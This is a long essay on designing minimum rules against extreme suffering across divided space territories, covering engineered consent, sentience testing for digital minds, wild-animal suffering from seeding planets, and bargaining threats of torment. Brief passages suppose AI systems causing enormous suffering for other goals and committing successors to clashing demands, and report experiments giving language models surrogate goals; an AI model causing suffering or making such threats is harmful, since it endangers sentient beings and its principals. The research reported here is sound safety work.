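If each of ten million people has a one-in-a-million risk of suffering terribly, the chance that at least one of them will is about 99.995%. Any government that founds a large city can therefore be almost sure that someone there will suffer terribly, for example from kidney stones. The rule makes sense only if it applies to particular practices and counts the suffering they add.

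The avoidability rule catches the careless historian, because he could have simulated the villagers without feelings. Its difficulty is the word "cheaply". Suppose that a charter calls a precaution cheap if it costs up to 5% of an activity's output. A company that could end its workers' misery for 2% would have to do so, while one that would need to spend 30% could leave a trillion workers in agony. The alternative is to weigh the cost against the suffering and require the precaution when

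C < vqS

where C is its cost, S is the amount of suffering at stake, q is the probability that the precaution would prevent it, and v is how much the charter requires actors to pay to prevent one unit of suffering. This treats large and small harms more sensibly, but groups that divided the universe because their values differed would have to agree on v.

The sadist could end the suffering by switching off his simulation, but he would lose everything he wanted from it. If the rule counts that loss as a sacrifice, a sufficiently devoted sadist can argue that he would have to sacrifice too much to prevent his victims' pain. The rule must therefore ignore any benefit that an actor gets from the suffering itself.

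The rule would also intrude on harmless ways of life. For example, a traditional community might refuse modern painkillers that could relieve its children's worst toothaches for almost nothing. A rule that covers family medicine is no longer the short, narrow minimum that different groups could accept, even though outsiders may well think the community should use the painkillers.

On paper, the threshold rule covers all extreme suffering, whatever its cause. It would therefore put nearly every government in breach because of accidents and disease, and perhaps because of the lives of wild animals. An enemy could even put another actor's share in breach by sending someone to commit torture there. With so many governments in breach, whoever enforces the rule could choose which ones to punish.

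The best design combines parts of all four. The absolute ban should cover suffering that an actor aims at or knowingly produces. A separate, lighter duty could require cheap precautions against other extreme suffering, as in the two levels of the torture convention. Suffering above the threshold could trigger an inspection but would not prove guilt. Some groups that plan large digital economies would resist the ban on knowingly produced suffering because it could cost them money. If they refused to sign, a ban on only the suffering that actors aim at would still be worth having, though it may miss the larger source of suffering.

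### When consent can be engineered

All four rules would punish the ascetic unless they made an exception for consent. English law refuses that exception in some cases. In *R v Brown* (1993), the House of Lords upheld the convictions of a group of men who had injured one another in private, consensual sadomasochistic acts. The universal law is more permissive because it covers only "involuntary" suffering, but that word has at least two meanings.

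Involuntary suffering might be defined as suffering that is against the victim's will. A regime could then evade the law by creating minds that have no view about their treatment, or that approve of it. The law would also give uncertain protection to babies and many animals, which can hate pain but cannot refuse an arrangement. A safer definition would count suffering as involuntary whenever the victim has not validly consented. The law would then fully protect beings that can't consent, and disputes would instead be about what makes consent valid.

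Most of the conditions for valid consent come from medical ethics. The Nuremberg Code, which judges drew up in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, requires that the subject of an experiment have the legal capacity to consent, understand what will happen, and be free from force and deceit. The subject must also be able to end the experiment. This last condition distinguishes an ascetic, who can stop, from someone who agrees to a thousand years of pain and is held to it despite begging for release after an hour.

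An engineered victim could pass all these tests. Its maker might give it full information and a button that stops the pain, but design it never to press the button. A rule modelled on Nozick's restriction would disregard this consent, but courts would also need a rule for minds altered after their creation. If a regime edits a prisoner until he agrees to his torment, inspectors could restore an earlier copy and ask whether it consents, which they couldn't do for a mind built to agree from the start.

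The simplest solution for such minds is a charter that presumes extreme suffering is involuntary whenever the party causing it, or an ally of that party, designed or edited the victim's desires. This presumption could apply even if nobody can prove that the designer foresaw the victim's consent. A related rule in the Inter-American torture convention of 1985 counts methods intended to obliterate a victim's personality as torture even if they cause no pain.

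This presumption would also restrict some sincere people. A monastic order that created digital novices with a taste for austerity could not put them through its harshest disciplines. It could still accept volunteers whom others had raised, and the novices it created could still practise milder disciplines. This loss is minor compared with the benefit of closing a loophole that any torturer with enough computing power could use.

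A mind that feels pain but is not bothered by it is a different case. Some people with brain damage report this, a condition called pain asymbolia. An engineered mind like this might not be suffering, in which case the minimum rule would not apply to it. But an inspector would have trouble telling it apart from a mind that suffers and has been ordered to deny it.

### When nobody can test for sentience

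The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed a way to make policy without first settling which beings are sentient. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence supports a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known about the being to design and assess precautions. He argues that policymakers should then take precautions in proportion to the risk. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, to judge what is proportionate, because that judgment depends on values as well as science.

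The approach has already influenced legislation. Birch led a 2021 review for the British government that checked for eight signs of sentience, such as tending wounds and giving up something valuable to avoid pain. The reviewers found strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and substantial evidence in some crabs, and Parliament included both groups in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

The same signs are much less informative in software. Birch describes a "gaming problem" in which a system that has learned from human writing can imitate expressions of pain whether or not it feels anything. A regime could also train its victims to insist that they feel fine. Inspectors would therefore need evidence about how a system works inside, but theories of consciousness differ on which internal features matter.

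Recent work on AI welfare has not resolved this. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), Birch warned that millions of users may wrongly attribute consciousness to chatbots, and that a real but very alien form of consciousness might go unrecognised. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued the same year that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious. Anthropic took a modest precaution in 2025 by letting some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. In a 2026 document on Claude's character, it described the model's moral status as uncertain.

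Legislators can also try to decide by law who counts as sentient. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient. Whatever the bill's merits for present systems, a fanatical government could pass the same kind of law about minds it planned to torment. Whoever controls a share therefore can't be left to decide alone who counts as sentient there, and a citizens' panel would have to draw its members from many shares.

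A rule that defines cruelty by its aim depends least on knowing whether digital minds can suffer. Someone who builds a digital hell because he wants its inhabitants to suffer must believe that they can. A charter could forbid the attempt, much as criminal law punishes a man who fires into an empty bed that he believes is occupied. Its enforcers would not need to prove that the inhabitants feel anything. Novelists and players of violent games would not break the rule, because they do not believe that their characters suffer. A fanatic might falsely claim that he did not believe it either, but this would be hard to maintain if he had spent a galaxy's energy on making his victims as lifelike as possible.

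Under the other rules, the evidence required could depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Wrongly protecting an unfeeling program from torture only stops someone from being cruel to it, while wrongly requiring costly welfare measures for every piece of software that might feel something burdens whole economies for no benefit. A realistic possibility of sentience should be enough for the ban on deliberate torment, while expensive duties towards digital workers should require stronger evidence.

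## Whether spreading wild ecosystems to other worlds would count as cruelty

A group that received a share of space might want to fill it with wild ecosystems. Many of the animals there would starve or be eaten alive, even if the founders meant them no harm. A minimum rule against cruelty would forbid this only if it covered suffering that people foresee but don't intend. The answer also depends on how much wild animals suffer, and the evidence on that is weaker than some researchers once thought.

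### Proposals to spread life

Directed panspermia means deliberately sending microbes to lifeless worlds. The chemist Michael Mautner proposed it with Gregory Matloff in 1979. *Directed Panspermia* (2010), a post on the interstellar flight blog Centauri Dreams, quotes Mautner as saying that "we have a moral obligation to plan for the propagation of life". The physicist Claudius Gros proposes a version called the Genesis project, in which robotic probes would seed planets that stay habitable too briefly for complex life to arise unaided.

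Centauri Dreams reports that the philosopher Asher Soryl and the futurist Anders Sandberg think the cargo could be as small as one kilogram of freeze-dried bacterial spores, which could survive for millions of years.

The senders would gain almost nothing, so their only motive would be that they value life itself, as *SETI in vivo* (2017) points out. For people who do, Sivula's *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (2022) sets out the case for spreading it. Earth will stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some red dwarf stars will shine for trillions of years. Life may be rare in our galaxy, and humanity, the only species able to spread it, may die out early.

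Terraforming means making another planet habitable for people, which would normally include building a biosphere. If settlers brought animals, any suffering would begin at once. Microbes might take billions of years to evolve into anything that can suffer, if they ever did.

### Why many expect suffering to be common in nature

Most wild animals die young. *Towards Welfare Biology* (Ng, 1995) lists clutch sizes of 6,000 to 20,000 eggs for a bullfrog, up to a million for an eastern oyster and two million for a scallop. In a stable population, nearly all of these offspring must die before they breed.

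Take a fish that lays a million eggs in her lifetime. On average two survive to replace her and her mate, and the other 999,998 die. Let q be the fraction of those that become able to feel before they die, d how bad such a short life is on average, and w how good a survivor's life is. The total welfare of the offspring is

2w − 999,998qd

| Fraction that can feel (q) | Young that suffer | Break-even value of w/d |
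|---|---|---|
| All | 999,998 | 499,999 |
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | about 5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | about 5 |
| None | 0 | none needed |

If all of them can feel, each survivor's life has to be good enough to make up for half a million short, bad lives. That may be easier than it sounds, because the short lives may be very short. If each consisted of one minute of agony, together they would total about 1.9 years. If the two survivors each lived ten contented years, the agony would have to be more than ten times as intense as the contentment to outweigh it.

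The result depends mostly on q, which nobody knows. An egg eaten before it hatches presumably feels nothing, and it is unclear when a larva begins to feel pain. Ng's test for sentience is whether a species behaves flexibly or only follows fixed routines. If the test also works for stages of life, it might exclude many larvae. The largest clutches in his table belong to scallops and oysters, whose adults may not feel anything either. Counting eggs therefore exaggerates the problem, perhaps enormously.

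### Ng's argument and its correction

Ng also offered a mathematical argument that suffering predominates in nature. He assumed that evolution motivates animals by making success enjoyable and failure painful, and that both feelings cost energy. Let E be the enjoyment of an animal that succeeds in breeding, S the suffering of one that fails, and n the number of failures for each success. Evolution gets the most motivation from a fixed budget by maximising E + S while keeping the total cost, C_E + nC_S, constant. At the maximum,

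nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

where E′ and S′ are the extra feeling produced by a little extra cost. If returns diminish, each failing animal suffers less than each successful one enjoys. Ng thought the failures would still outweigh the successes because there are so many of them, so that nS would exceed E.

Groff and Ng (2019) showed in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* that the last step was a mistake. Suppose feeling is proportional to cost raised to a power a, and eight animals fail for each one that succeeds.

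| Power (a) | E divided by S | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | Suffering is 4 times enjoyment |
| 1/2 | 8 | Equal |
| 3/4 | 512 | Enjoyment is 64 times suffering |

Returns diminish in all three cases, so Ng's assumptions don't settle which total is larger. Suffering is sure to predominate only if the square of the function also has diminishing returns, and there is no good evidence on whether it does. Groff and Ng therefore withdrew the general conclusion. Groff added in a forum post, *How much do wild animals suffer?*, that the correction does not show that enjoyment predominates either.

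Ng also argued, more simply, that an animal that starves or is eaten before it can mate has probably had a bad life, and the correction does not affect this argument. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an unpublished draft paper, adds that pain is a very effective way to steer animals away from danger, so natural selection would probably favour it on other planets too. Neither argument shows that suffering exceeds enjoyment, but a minimum rule forbids extreme suffering whether or not something good outweighs it. For the rule to apply, it is enough that a wild ecosystem would probably contain a great deal of such suffering.

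### The debate over seeding lifeless worlds

The philosopher Gary O'Brien (2021), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, thinks a seeding mission would probably have negative value. He also argues, without relying on total welfare, that people who create sentient beings have an obligation to them, much as parents do, and that people who launch microbes at a distant star can't meet it. This argument is persuasive when applied to settlers who release animals on a planet they control, but weaker for microbes, because their sentient descendants may appear a billion years later or never.

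Sivula concludes that seeding could be extremely good or extremely bad, and that humanity should wait until research settles more of the questions. He still argued for caution in his dissertation, *Essays in space ethics* (2025). Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, propose a temporary moratorium. Their agreement carries more weight because one of them leans towards biocentrism, which values life for its own sake, and the other towards welfarism, which values only how beings fare.

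Not everyone who values wild nature for itself favours spreading it. The American philosopher Holmes Rolston III argues that nature's "projects", from jumping spiders to Jupiter, deserve respect. On that view, covering a barren planet with life from Earth might be a kind of vandalism. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell replies that if you had to destroy either a planet with life or one without, you would probably spare the living one. His thought experiment suggests that life is worth more than bare rock, but it leaves out suffering, so it can't show how much suffering would be worth accepting for the sake of life.

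A biocentrist could say that a living galaxy is better than a lifeless one even if its animals suffer more than they enjoy. Sivula thinks this will convince only people who already value life's existence very highly. The animals would not benefit from that value, which makes it a poor reason for putting them through extreme suffering.

### Intention, foresight and double effect

A rule against suffering that people aim to cause would allow them to seed planets with either microbes or animals. Extending the rule to suffering that they are nearly certain to cause would rule out stocking a planet with ordinary wildlife, since some animals are bound to starve. Microbes are harder to classify. If each planet seeded with microbes has a 1% chance of producing sentient animals, someone who seeds one planet can honestly say that he doesn't expect any, but someone who seeds a thousand can be more than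 99.99% sure that at least one planet will produce them, provided the chances are independent. The rule should therefore apply to whole programmes. Otherwise, a thousand founders could each seed one planet and all comply.

A purely outcome-based rule would forbid the suffering whenever it arose, perhaps a billion years after the founder's death.

Founders might appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. It allows a person to cause foreseen harm if the act is not wrong in itself, he does not intend the harm, the harm is not his means to the good result, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will also kill some neighbours, may meet these conditions, but one who bombs the neighbours to spread terror does not.

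The founder of a wilderness doesn't intend the animals' pain, but he may be using it. If he brings in wolves to keep deer numbers down, he needs the deer to die but not to suffer. If he brings in wolves to scare deer away from young trees, he is using the deer's fear. Someone who relies on natural selection to turn microbes into complex animals needs early deaths, and perhaps pain as well.

The founder also needs a good enough reason. If he only wants a living planet, plants and microbes would be enough, so the animals' suffering is unnecessary. If he wants predators to hunt prey, he needs animals, but the hunt is then part of what he is trying to create, and the harm is harder to call a side effect. Under double effect, he still differs from a torturer, who would be disappointed if his victims felt nothing.

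Defenders of a rule based on foresight also have to explain why it forbids a wilderness but allows a city, where some residents are sure to suffer terribly too. The best answer is that people in a city can treat the sick and feed the poor, and that most of them do not die in agony as children. How much wild animals differ on this last point depends again on how many of their young can feel.

### Creating wild animals and leaving them alone

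*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* rejects what it calls the "logger argument", the objection that anyone who opposes creating wild animals must also favour killing the ones on Earth. The paper argues that it is wrong to conceive a child while planning to abandon it, but that this is no reason to kill orphans. Animals that already exist generally try to stay alive, whereas nothing is lost by an animal that is never created.

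The reply is sound, but it doesn't justify ignoring existing wild animals. If their suffering is a reason not to create more of them, it is also a reason to help them when someone can do so safely. Ng thought in 1995 that tampering with ecosystems was far too risky, though he hoped science would change that. A civilisation that could build biospheres would have less excuse for not helping. Creating a wilderness would still be worse than failing to improve an old one, because whoever creates it brings the victims into existence and may be unable to reverse the decision.

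### What planetary protection covers

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid the "harmful contamination" of the Moon and other celestial bodies when they study and explore them. States must also prevent material from space from harming Earth's environment, and consult other states before activities that might seriously interfere with theirs. The treaty does not define harmful contamination. The Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, publishes non-binding guidelines, and space agencies sterilise some spacecraft to follow them. The guidelines mainly protect science, since stray microbes could ruin the search for life on Mars.

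Article IX does not protect animals that people might create. A government could argue that once scientists have studied a planet and found it lifeless, seeding it harms nobody and so is not harmful contamination. Advocates of seeding already want to avoid inhabited planets. *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (2014) discusses seeding star-forming clouds instead. Choosing such targets would protect alien life, but not any sentient beings that later evolved from the seeded microbes.

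### Possible compromises

Worlds with only microbes or plants would satisfy people who value all life equally, though not those who value only complex or sentient life. But it would be difficult to keep animals from evolving there. On Earth, animals appeared roughly three billion years after the first microbes, and a planet around a red dwarf could stay habitable for much longer. Soryl and Sandberg mention genetic changes that might speed up evolution a thousandfold. If that applied to the whole path from microbes to animals, it would take only three million years. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* describes a "kill switch" that would destroy the seeded organisms if their planet turned out to be inhabited. A similar switch might stop sentient life from evolving, but mutants that had lost it would survive and multiply. A plant-only world is therefore safest where people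 live nearby and look after it.

Animals in ecosystems without predators would still suffer, because they would multiply until they starved or fell ill. Limiting births would help more than removing predators. In an example of Ng's, each adult has ten young, of which three survive. If a survivor's life is worth +2 and a short life −1, the total is 6 − 7 = −1. With five young and two survivors, it is 4 − 3 = +1. But natural selection favours animals that leave more surviving young, so large broods would return unless someone kept managing the population, which would make the ecosystem more like a well-run park than a wilderness.

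Limited reserves might reconcile the lovers and critics of nature who clashed over the stratified scheme. A deal that kept Earth's wilderness but left other planets without wild animals would give the critics most of what they want and suit nature lovers who are attached to places on Earth. It would not satisfy people who want living things everywhere. Some of them might accept artificial wildernesses whose creatures feel nothing, if there were a way to verify this.

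A moratorium is the easiest compromise to defend now, because humanity can seed a planet later but probably can't remove life that has spread across one. It would have to bind private actors as well as governments. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg expects small nations and rich individuals to be able to afford seeding missions very soon.

Waiting a century would lose a negligible amount of territory. Extinction is a much larger worry for anyone who wants life to spread, since Ord puts the chance that humanity will not survive the next century at one in six. A moratorium could address this risk by allowing people to build and store seeding probes but launch them only if humanity were about to die out. Biocentrists might accept that, but welfarists would have reason to object, since nobody would be left to help any animals that evolved.

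## Bargaining models of threats to create suffering

A group with no interest in cruelty might still build a torture chamber if its neighbours would give up resources to have it closed. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* makes a similar point about AI: a system could be willing to cause enormous suffering to serve some other goal, without wanting the suffering itself. Such threats also affect how rival groups would initially divide resources, because a group that can threaten its neighbours can demand a larger share.

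### Threats, trades, warnings and penalties

A threat is a commitment to make things worse for another party unless that party concedes something. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she would spend on things he doesn't value. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there.

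That test doesn't separate every threat from every trade. If Alice runs a profitable factory farm and Bob pays her to close it, he may also wish that she had never existed, but she isn't extorting him. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a threat as a harmful act that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. This description works better but is hard to apply. Suppose Alice would keep a thousand hens for profit but keeps a million because Bob will pay more to free them. Her offer is a trade for the first thousand and a threat for the rest, but only she knows how many she would have kept anyway. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, also considers it quite difficult to tell threats from mutually beneficial trade.

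To warn someone is to report a consequence without creating it. For example, Alice is warning Bob if she tells him that her hens will starve if he closes the road used to deliver their feed. A penalty is a harm imposed for breaking a rule, such as a fine for cruelty. Penalties look a lot like threats, since the court that fines Alice has no reason to want her poorer apart from enforcing the rule.

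### How a threat changes the division

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), John Nash extended his bargaining solution to parties that can threaten each other. Each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail. These commitments set the disagreement point, from which the parties bargain as in his earlier model. Nash observed that a threatener generally doesn't want to carry out a threat for its own sake, so the model assumes that each party is compelled to carry out its threat if talks fail.

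Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units of resources and get nothing if talks fail. The disagreement point is (0, 0), and each gets 50. Now suppose Alice can commit to harming Bob by 40 if talks fail, though doing so would also set her back by 10. The disagreement point becomes (−10, −40). Agreement now leaves them 150 better off in total than failure, and they split that gain equally. Alice gets −10 + 75 = 65, and Bob gets −40 + 75 = 35.

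If a and b are what Alice and Bob get when talks fail, Alice's portion is

(100 + a − b)/2

so a threat pays whenever it would hurt Bob more than it would cost Alice.

| What happens if talks fail | Disagreement point (Alice, Bob) | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| They leave each other alone | (0, 0) | 50 | 50 |
| Alice harms Bob | (−10, −40) | 65 | 35 |
| Each harms the other | (−50, −50) | 50 | 50 |
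| Alice harms Bob and enjoys it | (10, −40) | 75 | 25 |

With an effective ban on threats, Alice and Bob bargain from a disagreement point of non-interference. If both of them could make threats, neither loses anything from the ban. They would have split the resources equally anyway, and failed talks no longer leave each of them 50 worse off. If only Alice could make threats, the ban leaves her 15 worse off.

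In the bottom row, Alice is a fanatic who would gain 10 from the cruelty. She isn't threatening Bob in the strict sense, because she would do it anyway. She can truthfully warn him about her plans and offer to drop them in return for concessions. This gets her 75, compared with the extortionist's 65, and a law against threats would not stop her. Such a law might also encourage extortionists to pretend that they would gain from the cruelty. The minimum rule covers both cases because it forbids the cruelty itself, whatever Alice's reason for it.

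### Why caring about suffering makes a party vulnerable

A group that cares only about its own galaxies is hard to threaten if territory is easy to defend. But if Bob cares about suffering everywhere, Alice can pressure him by threatening to create victims inside her own share. She can demand more if he cares more. If Bob valued the cruelty at −90 instead of −40, Alice would get 90 of the 100 units. The same cruelty would distress every other group that shares his concern, so she could make demands of all of them at once.

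MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others. Such people could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

In Nash's model nobody does, because the parties understand each other perfectly and always agree. Real bargainers make mistakes. Suppose there is a probability r that Bob refuses and the talks collapse. Alice still does better by threatening than by settling for 50 if

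65(1 − r) − 10r > 50

which is true whenever r is below 0.2. Even an Alice who gets no pleasure from cruelty would accept almost a one-in-five chance of having to carry out her threat.

Bad timing can also cause conflict. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, both may commit before discovering that their demands are incompatible. Each could instead promise to back down if the demands clashed, but then the other would have a reason to demand more.

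Even rare failures matter, because so much suffering is possible and many theories of value give it heavy weight relative to goods. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the holder of a 1% share spends a hundredth of its power on torment, the expected power spent on torment is still about ten billion billion times the power needed to run the 19 quadrillion minds described earlier.

### Refusing to concede

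If Bob could prove that he would never give in, a merely greedy Alice would have no reason to threaten him. But in the example he gets 35 by conceding and −40 by refusing, so she may well doubt him. His proof also has to reach her before she commits to carrying out the threat, because after that his refusal brings about the harm. Refusal also would not stop a fanatic who intends to be cruel anyway.

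Baumann also points out that threateners may punish people who vow never to concede, because such vows leave threateners worse off and punishing them could discourage others. Threateners would direct the punishment at whatever those people really care about. Baumann doesn't think this rules out refusal, but it is one reason he looked for a defence that threateners would have no motive to punish.

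### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal gives an actor something harmless to dread, in the hope that others will threaten that instead. Baumann's example is a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If Bob came to dread the sphere as much as he dreads cruelty to animals, Alice could threaten to make one. He might still give her resources, but if the talks failed and she carried out her threat, she would make a sphere instead of torturing animals.

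People can't easily choose what to dread, so Baumann mainly has AI systems in mind, though he tentatively suggests that strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books may act as a surrogate goal for the success of a country or religion.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave as if they had a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens either to spend money on harming the model's user, for example through negative advertising, or to burn the same amount of money. The model was supposed to give in equally often to both threats. Instructions in a prompt worked poorly. Additional training worked much better, and so did a procedure in which the model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and responds to the new version without seeing the original. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on the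 model's other behaviour. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and measured only how the target responds, not whether a threatener would choose to burn the money.

For the method to work, Alice has to believe that Bob really dreads the sphere, and threatening to make it has to be about as attractive to her as the original threat. Baumann names private information as a major obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, since the parties usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. Groups that share a concern would also have to coordinate, because a threat of torment puts pressure on all of them, whereas a threat to make a platinum sphere affects only those who dread spheres.

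Surrogate goals work worst against fanatics. If Alice gains 10 from torment and loses 10 by making the sphere, Bob's dread of the sphere has to be 60 instead of 40 before it gives her as much leverage as torment does. Even then, she would choose torment if the talks failed and she were free to choose.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a negotiation that leave every party at least as well off, no matter how they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) illustrates the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country lets a trusted representative decide what to do. If both representatives send troops, the result is a devastating war.

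The countries can agree in advance that neither will raise an army and that each representative may send only their country's leader to claim the desert. They tell the representatives to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same choices. However, choices that would have led to war now lead to a harmless dispute. Neither country has to predict what its representative will do or agree with the other on what is fair.

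It is hard to check whether someone is following such instructions, especially when people make the decisions in their own heads. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore study promises that a court could verify afterwards. The parties write down moves in a game that has no consequences of its own, then reveal them and do what they had agreed to do for that result.

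*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets the parties pay each other. One example is based on Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve, and disaster follows if both dare.

| Moves | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, one swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

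Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as before but nobody is worse off. Part of the gain comes from a move that is best for the two players together but that one of them would never make without being paid. If both dare, they draw lots, and the disaster happens five times in twelve. If the disaster were torment, the scheme would make it less likely but would not rule it out.

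Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on random games of seven sizes, with 50,000 games of each size. Allowing payments made these improvements much more common. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because one player could then gain at the other's expense.

Another version lets the parties keep their original demands and renegotiate if the demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes computer programs that do this by replacing a wasteful outcome with one that is better for both sides. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, under certain assumptions this leaves nobody worse off than if they had given in completely. That would be very valuable to Bob, who might lose the resources but would not also see the torment carried out. One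 assumption is that each party can verify how the other would have acted in different circumstances, which would be hard for rival groups.

All these schemes can fail if someone makes the wrong commitment too early. The agenda gives the example of AI developers who forbid their system to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. Making conflict safer may also encourage people to demand more, and others who expect this will refuse to take part.

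### Penalties without cruelty

A minimum rule needs enforcement, which involves something very like a threat. When a court announces that it will seize Alice's resources if she torments anyone, it commits itself to harming her unless she obeys. A law against all threats would therefore forbid its own enforcement.

The law can distinguish penalties from extortion by what the threatened party must do to avoid harm. Alice can avoid a penalty by respecting the limit that binds everyone else, whereas an extortionist wants a concession from her. The charter should therefore allow penalties only for breaking a published rule. Enforcers should not keep what they seize, because that would give them a motive to find breaches.

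Above all, no penalty should involve extreme suffering. An authority that punished torturers by tormenting them would be doing what it was set up to prevent, and fanatics could claim that their own cruelty was law enforcement.

Nash's model also shows how large the penalties would have to be. With an expected penalty of 30, Alice would lose 40 instead of 10 by carrying out her threat. Bob would also lose 40, so the threat gains her nothing. If she enjoys cruelty, an expected penalty above 10 stops her from tormenting anyone for pleasure, but she can still profit from threatening to do it until the expected penalty reaches 50. If enforcers detect only half of all breaches, the actual penalties must be 60 in the first case and 100 in the second.

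A penalty of 100 equals everything Alice and Bob are dividing, and a court can't take more than Alice has. Cruel punishments would have no such limit, which may tempt enforcers to use them. It is better to stop the cruelty directly, for example by taking control of the computers that run the victims. Seizing the energy in someone's share could also hurt inhabitants who did nothing wrong, so even penalties that involve no torment need limits.

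### Would rivals accept and keep a ban?

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a legal system which reliably prevented such threats would be both stable and acceptable to all sides. In the example, Alice has reason to object, since a ban reduces her portion from 65 to 50.

The risk of failed talks gives Alice a reason to compromise. Suppose talks fail one time in ten, with or without a ban. Without a ban, Alice can expect 0.9 × 65 − 0.1 × 10 = 57.5, and Bob can expect 0.9 × 35 − 0.1 × 40 = 27.5. If they ban cruelty but keep the 65–35 split, she can expect 58.5 and he can expect 31.5. Both gain, so even someone who profits from threats can find a ban acceptable. But in exchange for the ban, Bob has made the same concession that the threat would have won. If groups expect such concessions, they have a reason to acquire the means of cruelty before negotiations begin.

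Keeping the agreement stable is a harder problem, because Alice may be able to break it and demand more once she has received her larger share. Bob would do better to transfer her share gradually, or make the transfer depend on inspections, than to hand over everything when she signs.

The researchers who drafted the universal law think fanatics' threats may be more credible than their promises. If a fanatic thinks you are evil and threatens to kill you unless you help him, you will probably believe him. You would have less reason to believe a promise to support you in return for your help. Nazi Germany, for example, signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union in 1939 and invaded it two years later.

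This asymmetry does not always help the fanatic, because extortion also depends on a promise. Bob has no reason to give in unless he thinks doing so will prevent the harm. If he thinks there is only a 50% chance that Alice will keep her word, giving in prevents 20 units of expected harm instead of 40. Distrust therefore reduces what fanatics can extort, but it also makes talks more likely to fail, and fanatics may then carry out their threats.

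### Bans on threats in international law

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids the "threat or use of force" against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter also lets the Security Council penalise violations with sanctions or military action, and lets states defend themselves against armed attack. A minimum rule could likewise pair a ban with penalties, though it should avoid the veto that lets any of the Council's five permanent members block sanctions or military action.

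Article 2(4) would be a poor model for the prohibition because it protects states from one another and does not protect people from their own rulers. If Alice threatened to torment minds she had created in her own share, she would not be threatening anyone else's territory.

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that if a particular use of force would be unlawful, threatening it is unlawful too. A minimum rule that followed this principle would ban threats of torment as well as torment itself.

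The judges split seven to seven on nuclear weapons, and the president used his casting vote in favour of holding that using or threatening to use them would generally be unlawful. The court could not decide whether this remained true in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. It also declined to rule on the policy of deterrence.

Nuclear deterrence is a standing threat to cause enormous suffering, mostly to people with no say in the decisions that might trigger it. A 2017 treaty bans the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them, but none of the nuclear-armed states has joined it. These states say that their threats prevent war, and any state that disarmed alone would weaken its bargaining position. Groups that relied on threats of torment for protection might refuse a minimum rule against cruelty for the same reasons.

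Chemical weapons offer a more hopeful comparison. Many states that accepted the 1925 ban on using them reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention forbids their use under any circumstances, and nearly every state has joined it. Governments probably found this right easier to give up because they had other ways to deter attacks. Groups in space might likewise give up the right to retaliate in kind for torment if they could protect their territory by other means. That would be easier if space favours defenders.

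## Statistical studies of the bans on torture and genocide

Most governments have promised not to commit torture or genocide, and these promises are the closest thing to a global minimum rule. Political scientists have spent more than twenty years measuring whether the torture ban changed how governments behave. Some found that countries that join the ban have worse records than expected, while others found that it helps in certain kinds of countries. Others think torture has declined but better reporting has hidden the decline.

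### Membership and violations

The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 176 parties to the Convention against Torture at the end of April 2026. The Genocide Convention had 153 parties in April 2022, according to the United Nations' *Ratification of the Genocide Convention*. Djibouti's accession in February 2026, recorded in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank's *Convention on the prevention and punishment of the crime of genocide*, brings the total to 154.

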